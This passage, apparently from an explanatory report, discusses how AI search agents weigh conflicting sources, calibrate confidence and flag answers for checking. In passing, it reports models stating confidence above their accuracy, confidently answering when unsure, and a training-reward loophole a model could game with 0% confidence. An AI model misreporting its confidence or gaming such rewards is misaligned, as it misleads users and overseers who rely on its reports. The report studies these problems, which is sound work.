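Under this ranking, a needless hedge makes a right answer worse, so a model shouldn't hedge everything. But the ranking only puts the outcomes in order. To decide whether a 10% chance of error justifies a hedge, a developer would also need to know how much worse each outcome is than the one before it. The ranking is also hard to apply to a question without an agreed right answer.

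Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override the models' default objectivity. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know about this instruction. In its own product, ChatGPT, OpenAI doesn't allow outside companies to introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

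OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, so some of the wording may have changed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the revision clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for questions such as "why is fasting good for diabetes?"

Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists honesty properties that the company assesses as part of adherence to the constitution. Claude should assert only what it believes to be true, express appropriate uncertainty, and avoid creating false impressions, including through framing. An answer that left out the warning about fasting would arguably create a false impression even if every sentence were accurate. But like OpenAI's rules, these properties don't determine which page deserves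 more weight.

Google has signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the Wikipedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, the code requires signatories to provide a specification of how they intend a model to operate, including its principles and how it prioritizes them. Signatories don't necessarily have to publish the specification.

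A company's models don't always follow its published rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the responses, including its own, and the test averaged fewer than three conversations per point. It also left out agentic tasks, so it reveals little about how a search agent handles pages that disagree.

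### Audits of debated questions

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found the one-sided answers from GPT-5's deep research mode and Microsoft's Copilot in an audit of nine systems in August 2025. The audit's 168 debate questions came from ProCon, a nonpartisan website that sets out arguments on contentious issues. A language model also rated how confident each answer sounded, from 1 to 5, and the researchers called an answer overconfident if it was one-sided and scored 5. On a sample of 100 answers, the model's ratings correlated with human annotators' ratings at 0.72.

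| System | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5, web search | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| YouChat, deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% |

Cautious wording doesn't guarantee a balanced answer. None of Copilot's answers counted as overconfident, yet nearly all gave only one side. A user who reads "fasting may help" knows that the answer is uncertain, but not that another page advises against fasting.

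More than 83% of answers from Perplexity's ordinary search mode were one-sided and more than 90% sounded very confident, so at least 73% had both faults.

Longer answers didn't solve the problem either. GPT-5's deep research answers averaged 142 statements, but more than half still left out one side. The wording of the questions may have contributed. Many presupposed a position, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and a model may reasonably treat these as requests for arguments on one side. But when the researchers gave GPT-5's deep research mode opposite versions of the same debate question, it gave one-sided answers to both. Under OpenAI's own rules, the factual content of an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases an objective question.

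The measure is crude because it tests only whether the other side appears at all. An answer with forty statements in favour and one against counts as balanced, while an answer that correctly dismisses a baseless position may count as one-sided. OpenAI's rule about proportionate attention sets a higher standard.

### Who decides that a source is unreliable

To assign one of the five types, an agent often has to judge the sources. If it treats the page that advises against fasting as one side of a research dispute, it keeps the warning in the answer, but if it treats the page as misinformation, it leaves the warning out. Cattan and colleagues define misinformation as content that is likely to be false, misleading or inaccurate, so applying that label requires a judgment about likelihood.

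The agent can read more than most users will, which is one reason to let it decide. The dates for Toyota looked contradictory in the search snippets and made sense only in the full articles. A user who got a list of years and a note that sources disagree would have to repeat the agent's reading. The agent also can't avoid making judgements, because it has already chosen what to search for and which pages to open. If it passes on every view it finds, established facts can look disputed.

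The main argument for leaving the decision to users is that the conclusion is theirs to draw. OpenAI describes forming opinions as "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". Users also differ in how much a mistake would harm them, so someone who takes insulin may want to see even a weakly supported warning. Agents can judge badly too, and the best model in Cattan and colleagues' test misidentified the type of disagreement for about a third of queries. An error by a widely used agent could reach everyone who asks the same question, whereas individual readers would make different mistakes.

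Supporters of agent judgement can reply that a hurried user might do worse than the agent. CONFLICTS can't settle this because it compares models with experts who had time to read the pages and discuss them. But a user can correct the agent's judgement only if they can see it, so an agent that drops a page needs to say so and give a reason the user can check, such as "this page is from 2015 and newer guidance replaces it".

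Agents may rarely need to declare a source untrustworthy. Of the 297 CONFLICTS queries where the pages differed, only five involved misinformation, while 177 (60%) involved complementary or outdated information. An agent can often resolve that kind of difference by checking dates, definitions or which group of people a page is about. The proportions would differ in ordinary use, but based on them, it seems sensible for an agent to settle disagreements on grounds that a user can check, and to state those grounds when it sets a page aside. When a dispute remains, the agent can keep both sides and describe the evidence for each.

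Someone still has to set the rules that the agent follows. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that more than 1,000 people surveyed worldwide largely agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec. The company changed some of the rules where they disagreed. A survey can help to choose general rules, but it can't establish whether a particular page about fasting is reliable.

### Wordings for the fasting question

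The right wording depends on what the agent learns about the three passages. The table gives invented wordings for five cases. The first case uses only the passages, and the others add an invented fact or change the question.

| What the agent knows | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Only what the three passages contain | Sources disagree. A few small studies found that fasting led to weight loss and lower insulin needs, and one page calls it an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes. Another page advises people with diabetes not to fast. If you take diabetes medicine, ask your doctor before trying it. |
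| The warning applies only to people who take insulin | It depends on your treatment. Fasting may help some people with type 2 diabetes, but the guidance advises against it if you take insulin. |
| The publisher of the warning has since replaced it | Current guidance supports fasting for some people with type 2 diabetes, under medical supervision. Older pages still advise against it. |
| The page that calls fasting an effective treatment sells a fasting programme and cites no studies | A few small studies found benefits, but another page advises people with diabetes not to fast. I left out a page that sells a fasting programme and cites no evidence for its claims. |
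| The user asked about a five-day water fast, which none of the pages covers | I couldn't find an answer in these pages. They discuss fasting in general, but none of them covers a five-day water fast. Ask your doctor before trying one. |

The first wording describes the studies as few and small to help the user weigh them. It avoids "most sources support fasting" because two of three passages is a weak majority and the pages may share an origin. It also avoids "experts are divided" because three passages from a web search can't establish what experts in general think.

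## Giving an answer a confidence level that matches its accuracy

None of the wordings for the fasting question includes a confidence level. An agent could add one, such as "80% sure", but a language model has no built-in measure of how often its answers are right, so developers have to estimate the figure. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) groups the methods for doing this by whether they use the probabilities of the generated words, a number the model states when asked, or the agreement between repeated answers.

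### Where the number comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Software can turn the probabilities of the chosen tokens into a confidence level. Villavicencio and colleagues did this for single words by taking the geometric mean of each word's token probabilities. For example, a word made of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 gets a confidence level of (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6)^(1/3) ≈ 0.76, or an uncertainty of 24%.

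The probability a model gives each word measures how predictable the wording is, which depends only partly on whether the claim is true. A model might be equally likely to call fasting "beneficial", "helpful" or "good", and each word would then get a probability of only a third, even though all three make the same claim. A model that copies a false sentence from a web page might give every word a probability close to 1. Developers who use commercial models often can't see the probabilities at all.

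Asking a model to state its confidence as a number can be done with any model and takes very little extra computation, but the number is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models have learned how people express confidence but not how often those people are right. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents' stated confidence was well above their success rate for all three prompting methods it compares, and suggests a further bias, that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to.

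The third method is to ask the same question several times. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) applies this method to single sentences. The model writes extra answers, and a second model checks which of them contradict the sentence. If 2 out of 10 do, the sentence's confidence level is 0.8.

Repeating a question measures how consistent a model's answers are, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will score highly. With a search agent, it also matters which steps the developer repeats. Ten answers written from the same pages can all repeat one page's mistake. Running ten new searches would test more, since the agent writes different queries each time, but ten deep research reports cost ten times as much as one.

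Confidence scores are sometimes a better guide to the right answer than agreement between attempts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash make 16 attempts at each of the 544 very hard search questions in *LoHoSearch*. A single attempt was right 9.3% of the time. Choosing the answer with the highest confidence score raised this to 24.6%, which was better than a majority vote. On questions this hard, the right answer may turn up only once or twice in 16 attempts, and a vote would discard it.

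### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that was right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), where larger groups count for more:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a test run in August 2026. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. The model then tried to settle them. The researchers removed 13 conjectures that were already settled or badly stated, which left 87.

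| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Settled | Share settled | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% | 47.7 | 23.0 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% | 56.8 | 12.4 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% | 54.8 | 10.7 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% | 45.0 | 4.1 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% | 90.0 | 1.0 |

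The contributions add up to an ECE of 51.3 percentage points. The model's probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 conjectures, but it settled 9.

Everyday answers are probably better calibrated than this. These were forecasts about unsolved research problems, made before any attempt. The model also chose the problems itself, so it probably picked many whose difficulty it had underestimated. The groups are also small. The 80–89% group had 3 successes out of 8, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 69%.

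The probabilities were still useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures with a stated probability of at least 75% (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with time for only a few conjectures would have done well to start with those given the highest probabilities.

### Why calibration is not enough

Perfect calibration may not help a user choose what to check, as with the agent that marks every answer 80%. The table compares three invented agents, including a similar one that marks every answer 70%. All three give the same 100 answers, 70 of them right, and the user has time to check 50.

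| Agent | Labels | ECE (points) | AUROC | Brier score | Errors found in 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 70% on all 100 answers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | about 15 of 30 |
| Informative | 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 25 of 30 |
| Overconfident | 99% on the first 50, 90% on the other 50 | 24.5 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 25 of 30 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so the informative agent gets the best score.

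The overconfident agent is as useful as the informative one to a user who can compare all 100 labels. But most people see one answer at a time, and they will probably not check one marked 90%, although half of the answers with that label are wrong.

A developer can correct the overconfident agent by replacing its 99% labels with 90% and its 90% labels with 50%. This doesn't work for the uniform agent, because its labels don't distinguish one answer from another. Isotonic calibration, a common correction method, uses past results to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy and never slopes downward. Applied to the groups of conjectures, it would turn a stated 55% into about 5% and a stated 75% into about 18%. The top two groups would both get 33%, because the highest group was less accurate than the one below it.

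A curve that corrects an agent's stated confidence can stop working as the agent keeps searching. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, fitted curves to the confidence that Mistral, GPT and Qwen models stated before retrieval, on questions that require several documents. The curves improved calibration after one and two rounds of retrieval, but made it worse for all three models after the third. A developer therefore needs to fit and test the confidence label on finished answers, because that is when the user sees it.

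### How well 2026 models do

The same model can look well calibrated on one test and badly calibrated on another. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts the models had no way of knowing. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Brier scores also improve with accuracy, so they don't measure calibration alone.

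Calibration errors are large on much harder questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a test of 2,500 expert-written questions. Its calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, which gives large gaps more weight. The table shows how the two best models on ConfidenceBench did on that exam and on LoHoSearch, where they could search the web. The exam results are February 2026 figures from the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

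| Model | ConfidenceBench, Brier score | Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy | Humanity's Last Exam, calibration error | LoHoSearch, accuracy | LoHoSearch, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 34% | 46% | 16% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.103 | 46% | 50% | 13% | 72% |

Across the 11 models tested on LoHoSearch, the calibration error ranged from 31% to 76%. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 35%, and a calibration error of 48%. Some models left out the requested confidence figure, which makes these numbers less precise.

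Part of the calibration error on hard tests comes from how researchers choose the questions. Humanity's Last Exam included only questions that several leading models got wrong, and the LoHoSearch team dropped questions that an older search agent answered correctly several times. Choosing questions this way makes even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. If a researcher keeps all 100 questions it got wrong and only 100 of the others, its accuracy on the remaining set is 50%, which is 40 points below its stated confidence. The effect is weaker when researchers select questions with one model and test another, but models often fail on the same questions. A calibration error of 50 points on these tests therefore doesn't mean that the confidence labels on ordinary answers are off by 50 points. There is much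 less evidence about how well calibrated current search agents are on ordinary questions.

Searching can make a model more confident in wrong answers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, got wrong with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was 88% without search, 90% when the prompt told it to search, and 95% after it had been trained to search. But on competition mathematics problems, its confidence in wrong answers fell from 97% without code to 87% after it had been trained to run code. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a web search nearly always returns something that looks like an answer.

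In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on questions with three retrieved passages each and found an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 40 points. Irrelevant passages raised the models' confidence. Adding passages that contradicted the correct one made calibration much worse but hardly changed average confidence, and Han and colleagues found much the same with health questions. The NOVA training method teaches a model to answer from its existing knowledge when the retrieved passages contradict each other. The resulting confidence score may be better calibrated, but users can't tell from it whether the sources disagree.

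Developers can also reward honest confidence during training. In one scheme that Xuan and colleagues tested, an answer with stated confidence *q* earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² if it is right and loses *q*² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is *p*, then:

expected reward = *p*(1 − (1 − *q*)²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*²

A model's expected score is highest when the confidence it states equals its chance of being right. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.24 if it states 95%. The scheme has a loophole. Right and wrong answers both score zero when the model states 0%, so a model can avoid a negative score by giving bad answers with 0% confidence. Xuan and colleagues closed the loophole by adding a bonus for right answers. Their trained search agents had an expected calibration error (ECE) up to 68% lower than the comparison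 agents and were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Developers' own reports focus more on whether a model answers at all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. On factual questions without search, it had 11% higher accuracy than Claude Opus 4.8 and a 6% higher rate of wrong answers. Anthropic describes a similar pattern in Mythos 5.1, which declines to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers. Neither result tests stated probabilities, but users depend more on a label to pick out doubtful answers when a model attempts more doubtful questions.

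### Whether "probably" tracks anything

An agent can express confidence in words, as OpenAI's Model Spec recommends by default. A phrase could be informative even if a model uses it differently from how people do. If a model wrote "perhaps" only when it was 90% confident, software could learn that pattern and translate the word into "90% confident".

Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 datasets to see whether phrases such as "I think" correspond to consistent levels of confidence. They measured each model's internal confidence from repeated answers and averaged it over all the sentences containing a given phrase. They then tested how well this average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same phrase. For GPT-5, the typical error was 11 percentage points on the same dataset and 26 on a different one. A table for converting phrases into confidence levels would therefore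 work poorly on medical questions if it were built from trivia questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed steadier, with errors of 8 and 12 points, but its phrases all had nearly the same internal confidence, so they resemble the labels of the agent that always marks 70%.

Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. A hedge from such a model is a weak sign of doubt, and the choice between "probably" and "possibly" adds little information. Because the study compares words with the stability of answers, it can't show how often a sentence containing "probably" is true.

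### Three things a label might mean

A label such as "high confidence" could refer to the chance that the answer is right, the agreement among the sources, or the quality of the evidence. These often differ, as in the cases below. The first two cases are invented.

| Case | Chance the answer is right | Agreement among sources | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten websites reprint the same false press release | low | high | poor |
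| The current official timetable contradicts five old blog posts, and the agent follows the timetable | high | low | good |
| The three passages about fasting | undefined, as the question has no agreed right answer | low | limited (a few small studies) |

Software can also confuse a confidence score with the chance that an answer is true. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, calculate two scores for each retrieved document. One is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the document contains enough information to answer the question. The other measures how sure the model is of its next word when it writes from that document. Both scores help to choose between documents, but neither measures the chance that the answer is true. Some of the test documents give a wrong figure for a company's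 results. Such a document could still get high scores on both, because it contains enough information to answer the question and the model could be sure of each word as it copies the figure.

### How climate scientists separate them

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, rates the evidence for a finding separately from the agreement about it. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out this scheme in a guidance note for the IPCC's fifth assessment report. Report writers rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to help judge their confidence in the finding, on a five-step scale from very low to very high.

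Likelihood has a separate scale, which authors use when they can put a probability on an outcome.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC uses "confidence" to mean a judgement about how well a finding is supported, while most research on language models uses it to mean a probability. An agent that borrowed the IPCC's terms without explaining them would risk confusing users.

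Readers often misunderstand the IPCC's likelihood terms, such as "very likely". In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people what probabilities they thought sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. Their estimates differed from the official meanings even when they could consult a table converting the terms to probabilities. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the work with 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages, in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*. People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they read "very likely" as less probable than it should be and "very unlikely" as more probable. Printing the numerical range next to the term in the sentence brought their readings closer to the official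 ones.

An agent that uses such words should therefore put the range beside them, as in "very likely (90–100%)", rather than in a help page. The range clarifies the intended meaning but doesn't make the stated confidence more accurate. If the model is right only 60% of the time when it writes "very likely", users will understand a false claim more precisely. More detail can also change behaviour in unwanted ways. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more.

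Agents also need to be careful with the IPCC's ratings for evidence and agreement. IPCC authors are specialists who assess a whole body of research. An agent that has read three pages would overstate what it knows if it reported "low agreement" or said that "experts are divided."

### A specification for a label

To interpret a percentage, a user or auditor needs to know what it refers to and how the developer computed and tested it. Here is an invented specification for the label "about 85% likely to be correct".

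| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| What it refers to | The single claim that 38 countries recognize same-sex marriage, as of the date of the answer |
| What it means | The chance that the claim is right, not the share of pages that support it |
| How the developer computed it | The model's stated confidence after its last search, corrected with a curve fitted to 2,000 answers that people had checked |
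| How the developer tested it | 400 new claims marked 80–89%, of which 84% were right; AUROC of 0.75 across all labels |
| Where it applies | Factual questions with one right answer, for this version of the model and its search tool |

Testing more claims makes the label more precise. With 400 claims and 84% right, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. With 25 claims, it would be about 14 points, too wide to distinguish an 85% label from a 75% one.

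Developers should also report calibration separately for contested and uncontested claims, because good overall calibration can hide overconfidence on the contested ones. Suppose an agent assigns 90% confidence to 1,000 claims, 200 of which are contested. If it gets 98% of the uncontested claims and 58% of the contested ones right, it is right on 900 of the 1,000, which matches its stated confidence. But on the contested claims, where users most need a warning, it is wrong 42% of the time, more than four times the 10% error rate that 90% confidence implies.

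The fasting question doesn't meet the first requirement in the specification because it has no agreed right answer to test against. The agent can leave out the confidence percentage and still report that one of its source pages advises against fasting.

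## Working out when checking is worth the effort

Even when an agent's confidence level is accurate, whether a user should check an answer also depends on how much time an error would waste and how long checking takes. Suppose an agent marks the claim that 38 countries recognize same-sex marriage as 85% likely to be correct. A student who puts the number on a slide might lose half an hour if it is wrong, while a publisher who prints it in a textbook might lose ten hours. If checking takes ten minutes, it is worth it for the publisher but not for the student.

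### A formula for checking

Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, *d* the chance that checking repairs an error, *L* the loss from acting on an error and *c* the cost of checking. *L* and *c* must be in the same unit, such as minutes. Checking saves *L* only if the answer is wrong and the check repairs it, so it pays when:

(1 − *p*)·*d*·*L* > *c*

Suppose checking repairs 80% of errors. The publisher can then expect to save 0.15 × 0.8 × 600 = 72 minutes, well above the 10 minutes that checking takes. The student can expect to save only 0.15 × 0.8 × 30 = 3.6 minutes. At these rates, checking saves time on average when an error would waste more than about 83 minutes.

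The student will sometimes repeat a wrong number. That counts as overreliance, but skipping the check is still the better choice on average. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about people who can either accept an AI's advice or solve the task themselves. As an invented example, suppose someone working alone would be right 90% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and a right answer is worth 60 minutes more than a wrong one. If working alone takes ten minutes of effort, it isn't worth it, because the expected gain is only 0.15 × 60 = 9 minutes.

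The value of *d* depends on the user as well as the sources. In the model from *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026), checking repairs a wrong answer only if the user notices the error and then finds the right answer. A user who notices 90% of errors and can correct 89% of those has a *d* of about 0.8.

Users can also give up on the AI for a task. One person interviewed for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) stopped using language models to find research papers, because sifting out the fake ones took at least as long as searching without a model.

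### What a flag is worth

A flag can save time by separating answers that need checking from answers that don't. Suppose a user loses 60 minutes by acting on an error and knows only that 85% of answers are right. Without checking, they lose an average of 0.15 × 60 = 9 minutes per answer. Checking would save 7.2 of those minutes but take 10, so they never check.

Now suppose the agent flags two sevenths of the same answers. The flagged answers are right 55% of the time, and the rest are right 97% of the time.

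| | No flag (97% right) | Flag (55% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving from checking | 1.4 minutes | 21.6 minutes |
| Best choice | don't check | check |
| Average loss, including time spent checking | 1.8 minutes | 15.4 minutes |

The average loss over all answers is (5 × 1.8 + 2 × 15.4) / 7 ≈ 5.7 minutes, so the flag saves about 3.3 minutes per answer. The saving comes from the user spending their checking time where most of the errors are, not from the agent being more accurate.

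The same flag is worth nothing to some users.

| Loss from an error (minutes) | Best choice without the flag | Best choice with the flag | Value of the flag per answer (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | never check | never check | 0 |
| 60 | never check | check flagged answers | 3.3 |
| 200 | check everything | check flagged answers | 3.7 |
| 600 | check everything | check everything | 0 |

Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected gain from learning something before making a choice. Information that can't change the choice has no value by this measure. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies the same idea to explanations of AI predictions.

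These figures assume that users respond perfectly to the flag, and real users may gain much less. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available in the task, but the decisions people made with those predictions captured only 30%.

### When checking does harm

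A user who checks a right answer may find an outdated or misleading page and change their mind, and there is evidence that searching can mislead people in this way. If *h* is the chance that checking turns a right answer into a wrong one, checking pays when:

(1 − *p*)·*d*·*L* − *p*·*h*·*L* > *c*

If *h* is 5%, the publisher's expected saving on an 85% answer falls from 72 minutes to 46.5, so checking is still worthwhile. The user who loses 60 minutes per error should still check flagged answers, but their average loss rises from 5.7 minutes to 6.2.

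If *h* is above about 14%, checking an answer that is 85% likely to be right does more harm than good, even if it takes no time. For an answer that is 97% likely to be right, the limit is about 2.5%. Higher stakes don't change these limits, because *L* multiplies both the harm and the benefit. "When in doubt, check" is therefore poor advice for answers that are almost certainly right, unless the user is very unlikely to be misled.

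If checking never does harm, the publisher checks every answer, so the flag has no value to them. With an *h* of 5%, the publisher should leave the 97% answers unchecked, and the flag saves about 18 minutes per answer by showing which ones they are.

### Where to set the threshold

If checking does no harm, the formula can be rearranged to give the confidence level below which a user should check:

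*p* < 1 − *c* / (*d*·*L*)

The table shows this threshold for a ten-minute check that corrects 80% of errors, and the lower threshold that applies if checking also makes 5% of right answers wrong.

| Loss from an error (minutes) | Check below, if checking does no harm | Check below, if it spoils 5% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 58% | 55% |
| 60 | 79% | 75% |
| 600 | 98% | 92% |

A developer who flags every answer below 79% will give the student too many flags and the publisher too few. The developer could instead set the threshold for the most cautious user, as designers of safety alarms often do. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this "fail-safe approach", in which the slightest deviation sets off an alarm so that the system misses as few critical events as possible, but most of the alarms are false.

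If an agent flags too many answers, users can be better off ignoring all the flags. In the 60-minute example, suppose the developer also flags another two sevenths of all answers, taken from the 97% group. Flagged answers are now right 76% of the time, and checking one saves an average of 11.5 minutes, barely more than the check takes. If the developer adds four sevenths instead of two, flagged answers are right 83% of the time, and checking one saves 8.2 minutes, which is less than the check takes. The user is then better off not checking and again loses an average of 9 minutes per answer, even though the agent still flags every answer it flagged before.

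As with detectors of source conflict, a larger share of flags is false when real problems are rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) identifies this as a main cause of alert fatigue among computer security analysts. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that verify citations, concludes that language models are worth using for this task only where errors are common or where a person later filters out the false alarms.

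### Evidence from alarms

Medicine has the most experience with ignored warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.3 million reminders that 112 primary care clinicians received over three and a half years. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one per visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point rise in the share that repeated an earlier reminder for the same patient. But they didn't gradually stop responding to newly introduced reminders, so the number and repetition of reminders seem to matter more than how long they have been in use.

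This was an observational study, so clinicians who received many reminders may have differed in other ways. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. Results from driving experiments also conflict. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable.

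Fewer, better-chosen warnings have helped in some hospitals. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre adopted stricter criteria that cut the number of alerts by 75%, and clinicians accepted more of those that remained. An easy first step for a search agent would be to flag each dispute once, even if the contested claim appears five times in a report.

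Holstein and colleagues tested selective prompting more directly. They asked 180 people to classify up to 30 distorted images in five minutes, either by accepting an AI's suggestion or by working alone. Some got a bonus for solving any image correctly by themselves, while others got a larger bonus that applied only when the AI's confidence was low. Average accuracy was 64.3% with no bonus, 63.2% with the uniform bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. On images that people usually classify better than the AI, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. However, it also led people to finish fewer images and rely less on the AI even where the AI was better. Like a flag, a bonus can direct effort to particular answers, and in this experiment it helped only when it was selective.

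### Letting the user set the stakes

The right threshold depends on *L*, which the agent usually can't infer from the question, because the student and the publisher may type the same words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a similar problem in scoring models' answers. Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it causes, but that harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. The paper proposes stating a confidence target in the instructions instead. With a target *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model's chance of being right is above *t*. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points.

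In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to follow a confidence target that the user sets in the prompt. When the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. An agent could use the same kind of setting to choose which claims to flag instead of which questions to decline. The developer should then tell users how accurate each setting was in tests.

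Most people probably don't want to enter a probability. *Universal Deep Research* (2025) describes a tool that lets users write their own research strategies. It reports that users found writing them tedious, even those who liked having control, and recommends offering a library of ready-made strategies that users can adapt. A search agent could similarly offer three settings, such as "just curious", "for work" and "a mistake would be serious", and convert each into a threshold.

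Alarm studies also give some support for adjusting warnings to the situation. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* describes an experiment with 30 participants in which caregivers responded to a larger share of alarms when the thresholds suited the patient's condition. Doctors themselves seem to take the stakes into account. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that doctors in an emergency department overrode 57% of medication alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least severely ill.

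### Answers in layers

An agent can avoid asking about stakes by writing its answer in layers and letting the user decide how far to read. Here is an invented example.

| Layer | What the user sees | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 38 countries recognize same-sex marriage. Some pages give 35 or 37. | a few seconds |
| Contested points | The pages with lower figures are older. Each figure appears with its date and the sentence it comes from. | 2 minutes |
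| Full evidence | Links to every page the agent read, including those it set aside, with its reasons | 8 more minutes |

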